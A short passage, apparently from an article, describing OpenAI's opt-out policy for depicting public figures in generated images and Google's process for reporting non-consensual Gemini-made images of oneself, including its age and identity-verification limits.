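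The real disagreement is over public figures. OpenAI's opt-out policy allows satire by default, so people who don't want to be depicted must object. This works for a president with a staff, but a minor actor or local councillor may never hear of the opt-out list. The policy also does little for private people. Generators usually haven't learned their faces, so the danger comes from someone uploading a photograph, which a list of names would not stop. In these cases, OpenAI relies on its checks of uploads and finished pictures.

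Google lets people report pictures or videos of themselves that someone made with Gemini without their explicit consent, but they have to find the material first, as under the Take It Down Act. They also need a personal Google account and must be at least 18, in a region where Google can verify their identity with a selfie. Anyone younger would have to report the fake some other way.
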